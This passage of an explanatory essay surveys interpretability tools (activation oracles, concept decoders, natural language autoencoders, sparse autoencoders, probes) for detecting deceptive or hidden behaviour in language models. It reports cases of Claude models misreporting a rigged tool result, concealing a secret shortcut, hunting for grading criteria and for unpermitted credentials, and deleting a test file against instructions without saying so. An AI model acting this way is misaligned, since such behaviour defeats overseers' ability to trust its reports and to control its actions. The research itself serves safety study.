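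These results support the claim that a general tool can work on models it was not trained for, but they give less reason to rely on any single answer. An oracle that finds the secret word 21% of the time is usually wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues note that it tends to answer even when it has little information. That may be acceptable when the auditor can check each answer, for instance by typing the word into the guessing game. The researchers also wrote two versions of each secret-keeping question and chose the better one using practice prompts with known answers, which an auditor without known answers could not do. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by about 10%.

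Oracles also only partly solve the problem of not knowing what to ask. Anthropic acknowledges in its post that an oracle will not answer a question nobody thinks to ask. An auditor can ask a vague question, such as what the model is thinking about, but still has to choose the wording and which activations to ask about.

### Training an explainer to predict behaviour

Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems, addresses the shortage of labelled activations differently. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train an explainer to predict text and behaviour from activations. They use what the model does next as the training target because nobody can directly observe what an activation represents.

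*Scalable end-to-end interpretability*, a post about this work, proposes training an AI assistant on a task it can do well only by learning something real about a model's internals, such as predicting what happens when someone alters an activation. Researchers should train the assistant on as much data as possible and design it so that people can read what it has learned. According to the post, "pragmatic" researchers measure progress on practical safety problems but tend to neglect how a network combines simple parts into complex ones, while "ambitious" researchers want to understand the whole network from the bottom up, which may be impossible. The post argues that an assistant could instead learn the network thoroughly while people ask it practical questions and check the answers.

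Huang and colleagues' explainer has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation a into a short list of concepts and then back into an activation-sized list of numbers:

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

W_enc gives a score to each of 32,768 concepts, b adjusts the scores, and TopK keeps the 16 highest and sets the rest to zero. W_emb turns these 16 scores into a form that the decoder, a language model, can read. The decoder uses them to answer questions without receiving the original activation. Because the encoder does not receive the question, it has to select concepts that would be useful for many questions.

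The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder on 48-token passages of web text. The model under study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processed the first 32 tokens of each passage. The encoder converted the activations of tokens 17 to 32 into concepts, and the decoder used these to predict the last 16 tokens. The researchers then trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumed about a user, such as the user's job.

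In one test, the model was asked for a large prime number, such as the 9,950th, and given the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to invent a clever mathematical method. The decoder was much more likely to reveal the shortcut. In another test, jailbreaks hid a harmful request inside a story about a dream. The decoder recognised the harmful action about half the time, and every other method less than 30% of the time. In both tests, however, the prompt contained what the decoder had to report, so a careful reader could have found it too.

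An auditor can check the decoder's answers against the list of concepts. When the model refused harmful requests, it usually cited concern for the user's safety. But when Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts and responsibility. This only weakly supports the decoder's answer, because the same description also covers full stops and references to future events.

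A stronger example is the model's error of ranking 9.11 above 9.9. The decoder's output described the model as processing times and dates in about 30% of such cases, and date-related concepts were among the most active in more than 90%. Meng and colleagues had earlier corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates, so the decoder's explanation agrees with an experiment that changed the model's behavior.

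Making the explainer easier to check can also make it less capable. On one complicated jailbreak, the decoder recognised the harmful request more than three times as often when Huang and colleagues let it read the activations directly, without the list of concepts. A commenter on the Transluce post still thought safety cases built around such lists were very promising, for much the same reasons as safety cases built on a model's written reasoning. The post's author replied by asking what tasks such a safety case should include.

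### Describing an activation without a question

Researchers can use an NLA without first choosing a question, so it comes closest to solving the problem of not knowing what to ask. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and nobody knew why. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on five such conversations, each of which ended in a different language. The NLA's descriptions kept mentioning the final language well before the model wrote in it, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue, and they hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

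The model seemed to have fixed on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the data and found examples of this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same observation. They also give more weight to an unprompted remark, because asking an oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian would have suggested an answer. In this case, though, the strange replies had already alerted them to a problem, and the NLA helped them find the cause.

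### How an NLA learns to describe activations

An NLA's two models are the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, and the reconstructor, which rebuilds activations from them. Both start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one whose activations it has to rebuild. Training aims to reduce the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one:

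L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where z is the verbalizer's description of h, and AR(z) is what the reconstructor produces from it. Nothing in this formula rewards a description for being true or even readable. The verbalizer could in principle write gibberish that only the reconstructor understands, and in some early experiments the text did become garbled while the score improved.

A warm start makes this less likely. The researchers cut off passages at random points and saved the model's activation at the last token before each cut. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features of the passage that a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbalizer then learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. The summaries are one model's guess about what another model might be processing, and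 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that using them introduces unknown biases.

In the main stage of training, the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes descriptions of an activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. The closer the result is to the original, the higher the description's reward, and training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely. A penalty stops the verbalizer from drifting too far from how it wrote after the warm start. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions to rebuild activations more accurately.

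### How much the descriptions capture

The researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the activations. An FVE of 0 means the rebuilt activations are no closer to the originals than this average is, and an FVE of 1 means they are perfect copies. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each is a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor produces (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), each is a squared distance of 0.18 from its original, so the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.5, or 0.64.

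The NLAs reached an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training, so a few paragraphs of text can carry most of the variation in an activation. The information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words, because the FVE fell only slightly when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French.

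But FVE measures variance, and something important can account for very little of it, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that a description contains 70% of what matters. Suppose the coding assistant's suspicion that it is being tested accounts for 1% of the variance in its activations. Leaving this out of every description would lower an NLA's FVE by only about 0.01. The suspicion could easily be in the 20–40% of variance that the descriptions miss, and nobody could tell from the score.

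The FVE is also an average over many activations from a single layer, mostly from text that resembles web pages and books. It may be lower for the unusual situations that a safety test creates, and it does not cover what the model computes at other layers. Explanations can score well even if they contain false statements, because the reconstructor can learn to ignore them.

A higher FVE does not always mean a more useful NLA. Within each training run, descriptions became more informative as the FVE rose, but some of the gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA's accuracy on one set of classification questions rose only from 83% to 86%. This NLA also had a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of the five tests. That comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways. Even so, a safety case could not use a minimum FVE as evidence that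 the descriptions left out nothing important.

### Changing a rhyme by editing its explanation

If a description captures something the model uses, editing the description should make it possible to change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a rhyming couplet. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually followed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit.

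The researchers edited this description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction, Δ, that should represent the change from rabbit to mouse. Then they added it to the model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. At a strength of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

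The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, including one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan for the rhyme may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may not fully preserve it. Replacing the activation with the reconstructed one, instead of adding a direction to it, had no effect on Opus 4.6.

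The experiment shows that at least some of the description corresponds to something that affects the model's output. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may only have made the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had been planning.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed the reward for even numbers to a penalty in the NLA's descriptions, and used the difference to alter one activation in the same way. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they added a random direction of the same kind. The edit contained no number, so this is better evidence that the NLA had picked up a belief that influenced the model's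 choice. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

### Explaining one model with another

Most of these explainers begin as copies of the model they explain. A developer therefore has to build a new one for each family of models, and if the original model has a hidden flaw, the explainer may inherit it. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (May 2026) describes a way to use one language model to explain several others. A small network called an adapter translates activations from the model under study into a form the shared explainer can use. Researchers can cover another model by training a new adapter without changing the explainer, although each layer needs its own adapter.

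The researchers had Qwen3-4B explain activations from models in the Llama, Gemma and Yi families, and scored its answers on their similarity in meaning to the correct ones. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen scored 0.369, while a copy of Llama using the same method scored 0.379. LatentQA and an activation oracle, which also used copies of Llama, scored 0.370 and 0.362. When the researchers reused an explainer that had learned on a different model and trained only the adapter, it scored 0.346.

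An outside auditor could fit one explainer to models from several companies and use it in their safety cases, provided that the companies shared the models' activations. But the tests used passages of at most 64 tokens and questions about their contents, such as a person's profession or the gist of the text, so they do not show whether one model can detect something that another is concealing. Karvonen and colleagues also cite evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models do, so an auditor who wants an independent explainer may have to accept a less accurate one.

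## Sparse autoencoders and automatic feature labels

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fall between narrow detectors and general explainers, because each feature is a simple detector with a written description, and a dictionary can hold more than 100,000 features. If SAEs worked perfectly, a developer could search the dictionary for problems that nobody had thought of, then use the relevant features as detectors with measured error rates.

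In the most ambitious version of this hope, which researchers call enumerative safety, a developer would list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous. Supporters want to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. Behavioural tests cannot establish this, but a complete list of features would cover the whole model. Supporters expect the list to include some unpleasant concepts, since a model needs some representation of deception to follow a crime novel. They therefore hope for a subtler claim, such as that no deception feature plays a part in how the model answers its users.

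### How an SAE finds features

Models seem to represent many more concepts than an activation has numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of the numbers, and these directions overlap. Researchers train SAEs to recover them. An SAE turns an activation h into a list of scores z, one for each feature, and then rebuilds the activation from the scores:

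z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m·d_m

Here W, b and c are learned, ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and d₁ to d_m are the directions of the m features, each with a length of 1. In the standard version, which Barez and colleagues set out in their survey, training minimises

L = average of [‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)]

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises high scores, which pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

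Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activation exactly from the first two, with scores of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with a score of 5. Training favours the third direction alone because its score of 5 is lower than the other two's total of 7.

The formula has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that recognisable concepts also rebuild activations with the smallest penalty, but sometimes they don't. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with "S". On the word "short", using both this feature and a separate "short" feature incurs a larger penalty than using only one. Training can therefore add the "S" direction to the "short" feature and leave the general one inactive on that word, which researchers call feature absorption. A general deception feature could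 likewise stay inactive on a kind of deception that has its own feature, and a developer who monitored only the general feature would miss it.

Some newer designs, such as TopK SAEs, replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active at once.

### How a language model labels a feature

The SAE provides only directions and scores, so its features have to be named separately. Most automatic labelling follows a method first applied to single neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The researchers showed GPT-4 the passages on which a neuron was most active, along with the neuron's activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. A model then predicted the neuron's activations from this explanation alone, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted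 and real activations.

OpenAI generated and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, one of its early models. It reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. It also warned that even a high-scoring explanation could fail on unfamiliar text, because it only describes a correlation.

A feature from an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B illustrates this danger. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label the feature based on passages that activated it, and it chose "mentions of living rooms". If a judge used this label to predict whether the feature was active on five of its top passages and five random ones, the label would earn a perfect score, because the top passages all mention a living room and the random ones probably don't.

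The feature also worked very well as a detector on English text, reaching an AUROC of 0.99 when Kantamneni and colleagues used it to pick out sentences containing the phrase "living room". The AUROC fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. When they had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and did not respond to the French one at all, so it detects an English phrase rather than the concept its label suggests.

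The scoring test would almost never reveal this. If one random passage in a thousand mentions a living room in French, the chance that five random passages include at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) make the same argument about a neuron that responds to "2000" but has a label that also covers "2001".

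They also checked how common such errors were among OpenAI's best labels. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8 and had GPT-3.5 list words or phrases that fitted each explanation. The neurons responded to 64% of these. Then they searched a large body of text for anything else that activated the neurons, and found that only 50% of what activated them fitted the explanation. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia. If these neurons had been used to detect what their labels described, they would have missed about a third of the cases, and half of the alarms would have been false.

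These results are partly out of date, because they concern neurons and an old model. SAE features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, and the language models that write and judge labels have improved. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini judged whether features would be active on 15 passages that the labelling model had not seen, and it agreed with human judges 97.3% of the time. But a better judge does not solve the living-room problem, which comes from the choice of passages. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), most of the variation in label scores comes from choices about how to set up the labelling and scoring, so two developers' scores may not be comparable unless they used the same procedure.

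Labels can also make useful features hard to find. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A developer who searched the labels for "Italy" would have missed it, and one who searched for "deception" could miss a relevant feature in the same way.

Even if every label score were reliable, the average over a dictionary could be misleading. Suppose 96,000 of its 100,000 features respond only to particular pairs of words and have excellent labels, while the other 4,000 account for nearly all of the reconstruction of activations and nobody can interpret them. The average score would still be very high. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describe an extreme case like this and recommend giving more weight to features that are active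 more often.

### SAE features against ordinary probes

A developer who already has labelled examples can skip the descriptions and train a probe on the feature scores. This could plausibly work better than an ordinary probe, because if the features match the model's concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them is less likely to fit chance patterns.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether one statement followed from another. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average scores differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on those features. They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary methods that use the activations directly. To avoid choosing methods with hindsight, they selected the best method for each task on one set of examples and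 measured its performance on another, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without.

With plenty of training data, the SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes gave no average improvement when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. Compared directly with ordinary logistic regression, they did no better when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

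One apparent success of SAE probes depended largely on an unequal comparison. When they could use every token of a text and the ordinary methods could use only the last one, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks. This fell to 8.7% once the researchers added an attention probe that could also use every token. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that the same thing happened throughout the project, although the researchers had wanted SAEs to win.

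Google DeepMind's team found much the same in 2025 when detecting harmful requests, a problem closer to a safety case. Smith and colleagues trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on new datasets, which included new jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 on the new datasets. No single SAE feature fit even the training examples well. A probe using about 20 features did fit them, but was distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new datasets. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

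After this and similar failures elsewhere, the team decided to put less effort into basic SAE research. Smith and colleagues reason that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

SAE features could still be meaningful despite these experimental results. "Harmful intent" may depend on the judgement of whoever wrote the labels rather than correspond to any small set of concepts in the model. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a perfect dictionary might give probes only a slight advantage. For a failure that a developer can already name and illustrate with examples, though, an ordinary probe looks like the better choice, and it takes fewer resources to build.

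SAEs did help both teams find faults in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks was very good at separating harmless prompts from harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before training any probes, so the SAE contributed to the ordinary probe's excellent result. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in other datasets, but they could also find these faults by looking at what activated an ordinary probe.

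### Whether the features are real

SAEs matter most when a developer has no labelled examples. The developer then needs some other reason to think that the features correspond to anything in the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined whether the usual scores provide that reason.

The first test used artificial activations for which the right answer was known. Each was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200, some common and some very rare. The four SAE designs tested each had the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but a TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7–9%, so the reconstruction score could not have identified the better dictionary.

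Nearly all the recovered directions were the most common ones, because a direction that appears once in a million tokens adds almost nothing to the average reconstruction error that training minimizes. This is a problem for auditors, since a plan to deceive someone may be just as rare in the text they use to train the SAE. However, real activations may have more structure than the random directions in this experiment. The SAE's design also affected the results. When all the directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a closely related design recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

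Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on activations from real models, including Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with versions in which they held part of the SAE at or near random values. The restricted versions did almost as well:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
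| Editing the model through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted versions could still learn something. In one of them, the directions could move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). A direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a true direction at a right angle to its starting point. The comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than the word "random" suggests, but it shows that a good label score is poor evidence that training has found the model's own concepts. A conference paper listed in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, makes a stronger claim. According to its title, such metrics "do not distinguish trained and random transformers", even though a random transformer has not learned any concepts.

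Other researchers are trying to fix the known faults. *C²R* describes a change to SAE training that reduces both absorption and splitting (where one feature divides into several narrower ones). The change made no significant difference to label scores. If label scores can stay the same when a dictionary has fewer silent features, a developer who wants to report the improvement will need a different measure.

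### Features in the Claude Mythos Preview system card

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model, describes an SAE trained on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic used the SAE's features to look for bad behaviour during training. The team started from a list of concepts that included deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). An automated system found matching features by comparing activations on pairs of texts with and without each concept. The researchers added other features they came across while investigating particular transcripts.

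The researchers periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A Claude-based system grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story about it. The researchers then read the most worrying transcripts themselves.

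This is closer to a collection of narrow detectors than to enumerative safety, since most of the search began from named concepts. The threshold determines roughly how many transcripts each feature flags, but it does not show how many bad transcripts fall below it. Anthropic presents the results as case studies, without error rates.

The case studies are still informative. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a computer's files for information about how its task would be graded. The model eventually found the grading criteria. In another episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool for deleting them. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while it considered emptying the files instead, which it then did. This was a valid solution, so checking only the result would probably have raised no concern. Anthropic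 worried that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

Anthropic also tested what some features do. In one transcript, the model searched another program's memory for login credentials it did not have permission to use, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model did not consider the search and tried ordinary methods. When they amplified it, the model also searched less often, because it more often recognised the action as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification made bad behaviour more common, but strong amplification made it less common.

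The label "unsafe and risky code" may be a good description of when the feature is active, but nobody could have predicted from it that turning the feature up would make the model safer. A developer making the enumerative argument would need experiments like these for every suspicious feature, in more than one setting.

### Why the list is incomplete

Another episode in the system card shows how a feature can be missing. The model deleted a test file, although its instructions ruled out changing any test files, and did not mention the deletion. Descriptions from an activation verbalizer, the part of an NLA that writes them, referred to grading on about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the descriptions and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. If that is right, someone could have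 inspected every feature in the SAE without learning that the model was thinking about a grader.

There is also whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Every activation is the sum of the part that the features rebuild and a leftover error:

h = ĥ + e

Checking every feature covers only the reconstruction ĥ, not the error e. Smith and colleagues found that the error can contain information relevant to safety. When they trained a linear probe on reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its performance fell by only about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts, but by 0.048 on the new datasets and jailbreaks. Small errors can also add up across layers. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment with cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that reconstruct what a model's MLPs add to its activations. When researchers replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with these reconstructions,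 its top next-token prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the random values from which its training starts. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train an SAE twice on the same data from different starting values, often fewer than half of the features are the same. Common, clear features tend to reappear and rare ones tend not to. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also finds that SAEs can work well without having reproducible features. The small example above shows why this is possible, since two different sets of features rebuilt (3, 4) exactly. A developer who finds no dangerous feature in one dictionary might therefore find one in another trained on the same data.

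Finally, the labels have to be right. If a dictionary contains ten dangerous features, and each label independently has a 90% chance of revealing the danger, there is only a 35% chance that all ten labels will do so (0.9¹⁰).

One reply from defenders of SAEs is to train larger dictionaries, as Anthropic's comment about the missing feature implies. This might add rare features, but it also tends to split existing ones into narrower pieces. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs for image models on pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, and found that dictionaries of moderate size matched human concepts best. The result may not carry over to language models, but it is a reason to doubt that size alone will solve the problem.

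Another reply is to change the model. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers fine-tune a language model together with its SAE and keep the feature directions nearly at right angles to each other. This makes it more likely that each activation has only one correct breakdown into features. A developer using this method would have to accept a restricted model and would still need to show that the features capture everything that matters.

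The most convincing defence of SAEs is that they can be useful without being complete. Despite their negative results, Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to help researchers investigate strange, unexplained behaviour, and auditors have used them to look for a hidden objective in a model organism. A feature can lead an auditor to a real problem even if the dictionary is missing thousands of other features, and the auditor can confirm the problem by reading the transcripts or experimenting on the model. A search that finds nothing is much harder to use in a safety case, because the developer cannot tell whether the model is safe or the relevant feature is missing.

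## The cases for combining the tools and for relying on neither

An auditor might notice a suspicious SAE feature and then confirm the problem by experimenting on the model. Some researchers think general explainers should be used in the same way, to suggest what might be happening inside a model so that a narrower method can test it. Others doubt that any combination of current tools can provide much support for a safety claim about preventing a catastrophe.

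### Proposing with one tool and testing with another

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using NLAs this way, as a convenient source of hypotheses that researchers then check with other methods, which may take more resources. The explainer's mistakes take up the auditor's time, but the checks should keep most of them out of the safety case. Suppose an explainer proposes 20 hypotheses about a model, 4 of them right, and the follow-up test confirms 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. On average, 3.6 right hypotheses and 0.8 wrong ones pass, so about 82% of the confirmed hypotheses are true, compared with 20% of the original proposals.

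This works only if the test does not repeat the explainer's mistakes. If the test confirmed half of the wrong hypotheses, 8 wrong ones would pass, and only 31% of the confirmed hypotheses would be true. An NLA's reconstruction score is a poor test for this reason. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA whose training started from deliberately implausible descriptions. That NLA rebuilt activations almost as accurately as ordinary NLAs, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

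The compute required is another reason to divide the work. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A developer can run an NLA on a few puzzling transcripts, train a probe to detect whatever it finds, and then run the probe on every transcript. The safety case would cite the probe's error rates and not need to mention the explainer.

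### The user who seemed to be Russian

One example is the search for the reason that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 switched languages, which was part of the audit before the model's release. Anthropic's system card for the model describes one of the conversations. A user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and an early version of the model replied in Russian. At the word "next", before any mention of vodka, the explainer was already describing the text as Russian. At "sitting", it described broken English that someone had probably translated from Russian. (The system card calls the tool an activation oracle, but it wrote free descriptions instead of answering questions, and the later paper calls it an NLA.)

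Descriptions like these led the researchers to hypothesize that the model took the user for a Russian speaker without good reason, and that it had learned to do so from training examples with translated prompts but untranslated replies.

The claim that the model represented the user as Russian has good support. An SAE feature for Russia also became active at "next", so the explainer had probably not invented the connection, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". It is less clear that this representation made the model switch languages, because all five conversations the researchers studied ended in a switch. If the explainer also named foreign languages in many conversations that stayed in English, the representation could not explain the switching by itself. A more direct test would be to suppress the Russia feature and see whether the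 model replied in English.

The faulty training data is the most independent confirmation, because it doesn't depend on reading activations. The hypothesis described a specific kind of mistake, and the researchers found it in the data. But a large dataset contains many kinds of mistake, so finding one doesn't show that it caused the behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write only that the data corroborated their hypothesis, whereas Anthropic says in its summary of the research that the data caused the switching. Training the model again without those examples would show whether they caused it.

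### The tool that returned 492

More worryingly, the same audit found that when a tool returned a surprising result, Opus 4.6 sometimes told the user that the tool had returned the expected one. In one test, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Its instructions presented tool results as hidden from the user, but also required it to report them accurately.

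SAE features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model meant to deceive the user. They computed an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output, either directly or through other features. An "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result pushed the model towards 492, but an "ends in 91" feature pushed it more strongly towards 491. The second feature came from the model's processing of the question, before it called the tool. The model had apparently worked out the answer itself and reported that instead of the tool's result.

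Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present this as proposing a hypothesis and then testing it. In their account, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had reused its own answer, and the attribution graph supported this. The system card, published three months earlier, gives a different order. There, SAE features raised the suspicion of deception, the graph gave a more innocent explanation, and the NLA helped with the further question of whether the model knew its report was false. The two accounts are compatible, but the earlier one gives less reason to think the idea came from the NLA.

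The answer to the further question was less reassuring. Anthropic concluded that the model reported 491 because of its earlier calculation and then recognised that the report was misleading. Just after "491", the explainer described the assistant as about to complete a deceptive response, and deception features were active there too. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" This check uses only text, so faults in tools that read activations cannot affect it.

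There is good evidence for the early calculation, but not for the absence of any intention to deceive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that there was no such intention because the explainer's output mentioned deception at the misreported answer but not on the tokens before it. But an explainer can leave things out, and this one read only one layer. The attribution graph can't rule out an intention either, because one that matched no feature in its dictionary would not appear in the graph. The graph also estimates effects mathematically, so suppressing the "ends in 91" feature and seeing whether the model then reported 492 would test the explanation more directly.

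Even if the innocent explanation is right, a safety case would have to account for a model that gave a false report, apparently registered that it was false and did not correct it. Anthropic found no evidence that the behaviour spreads to other kinds of deception, but acknowledges that it could in theory.

This workflow is most convincing when researchers already have strange behaviour to explain, as they did in both cases. If the explainer suggests nothing, researchers have no hypothesis to test.

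### Why Nanda expects interpretability to be unreliable

In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, criticises his former view that interpretability offers a route to highly reliable safeguards. He had reasoned that a sophisticated deceptive AI could say whatever its testers wanted to hear, but that faking its internal processes would be much harder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expressed similarly high hopes in an essay, suggesting that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically instead of discovering them one at a time.

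Nanda thinks people who argue this way hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Tools such as SAEs have errors and often miss things, and it is hard to know how much they miss because nobody has a true account of a model's computation to compare them with. Models also seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of messy rules and special cases. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he isn't sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools could not read them.

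The part of Nanda's argument most relevant to safety cases is about proving a negative. Finding a deceptive mechanism is evidence of deception, but a researcher who finds none may have missed one. He asks how much of a model someone would have to understand to rule deception out, and whether even 99.99% would be enough.

One reader replied that understanding 99.9% of a model would be enough, because a developer could turn that part into a working model and leave out the remaining 0.1%, which might contain deception. Another reader agreed in principle but said that existing explanations account for roughly 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they address. According to a third reply, a reconstruction made of SAE features could carry over unwanted behaviour, because the features may not mean quite what people think and their exact strengths may carry extra information.

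Nanda's claim concerns only safeguards for superintelligent systems, and his rough standard for high reliability is a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He is not very confident in the claim, partly because large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research might change the field in ways he can't predict. He also thinks behavioural tests fall short of the same standard, so a developer could not meet it by relying on those instead.

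He does not think developers should give up on interpretability either. Later in 2025, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes" and wanted a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. In the earlier post, he recommends using probes as a first check that takes little compute and triggers more compute-intensive checks. He also thinks interpretability could be very good for suggesting explanations for strange behaviour.

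### The pragmatic vision

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind changed its approach. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely but was disappointed with its own and others' progress. It now picks problems that matter for safety, tries the simplest methods first, and measures progress on objective tasks, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

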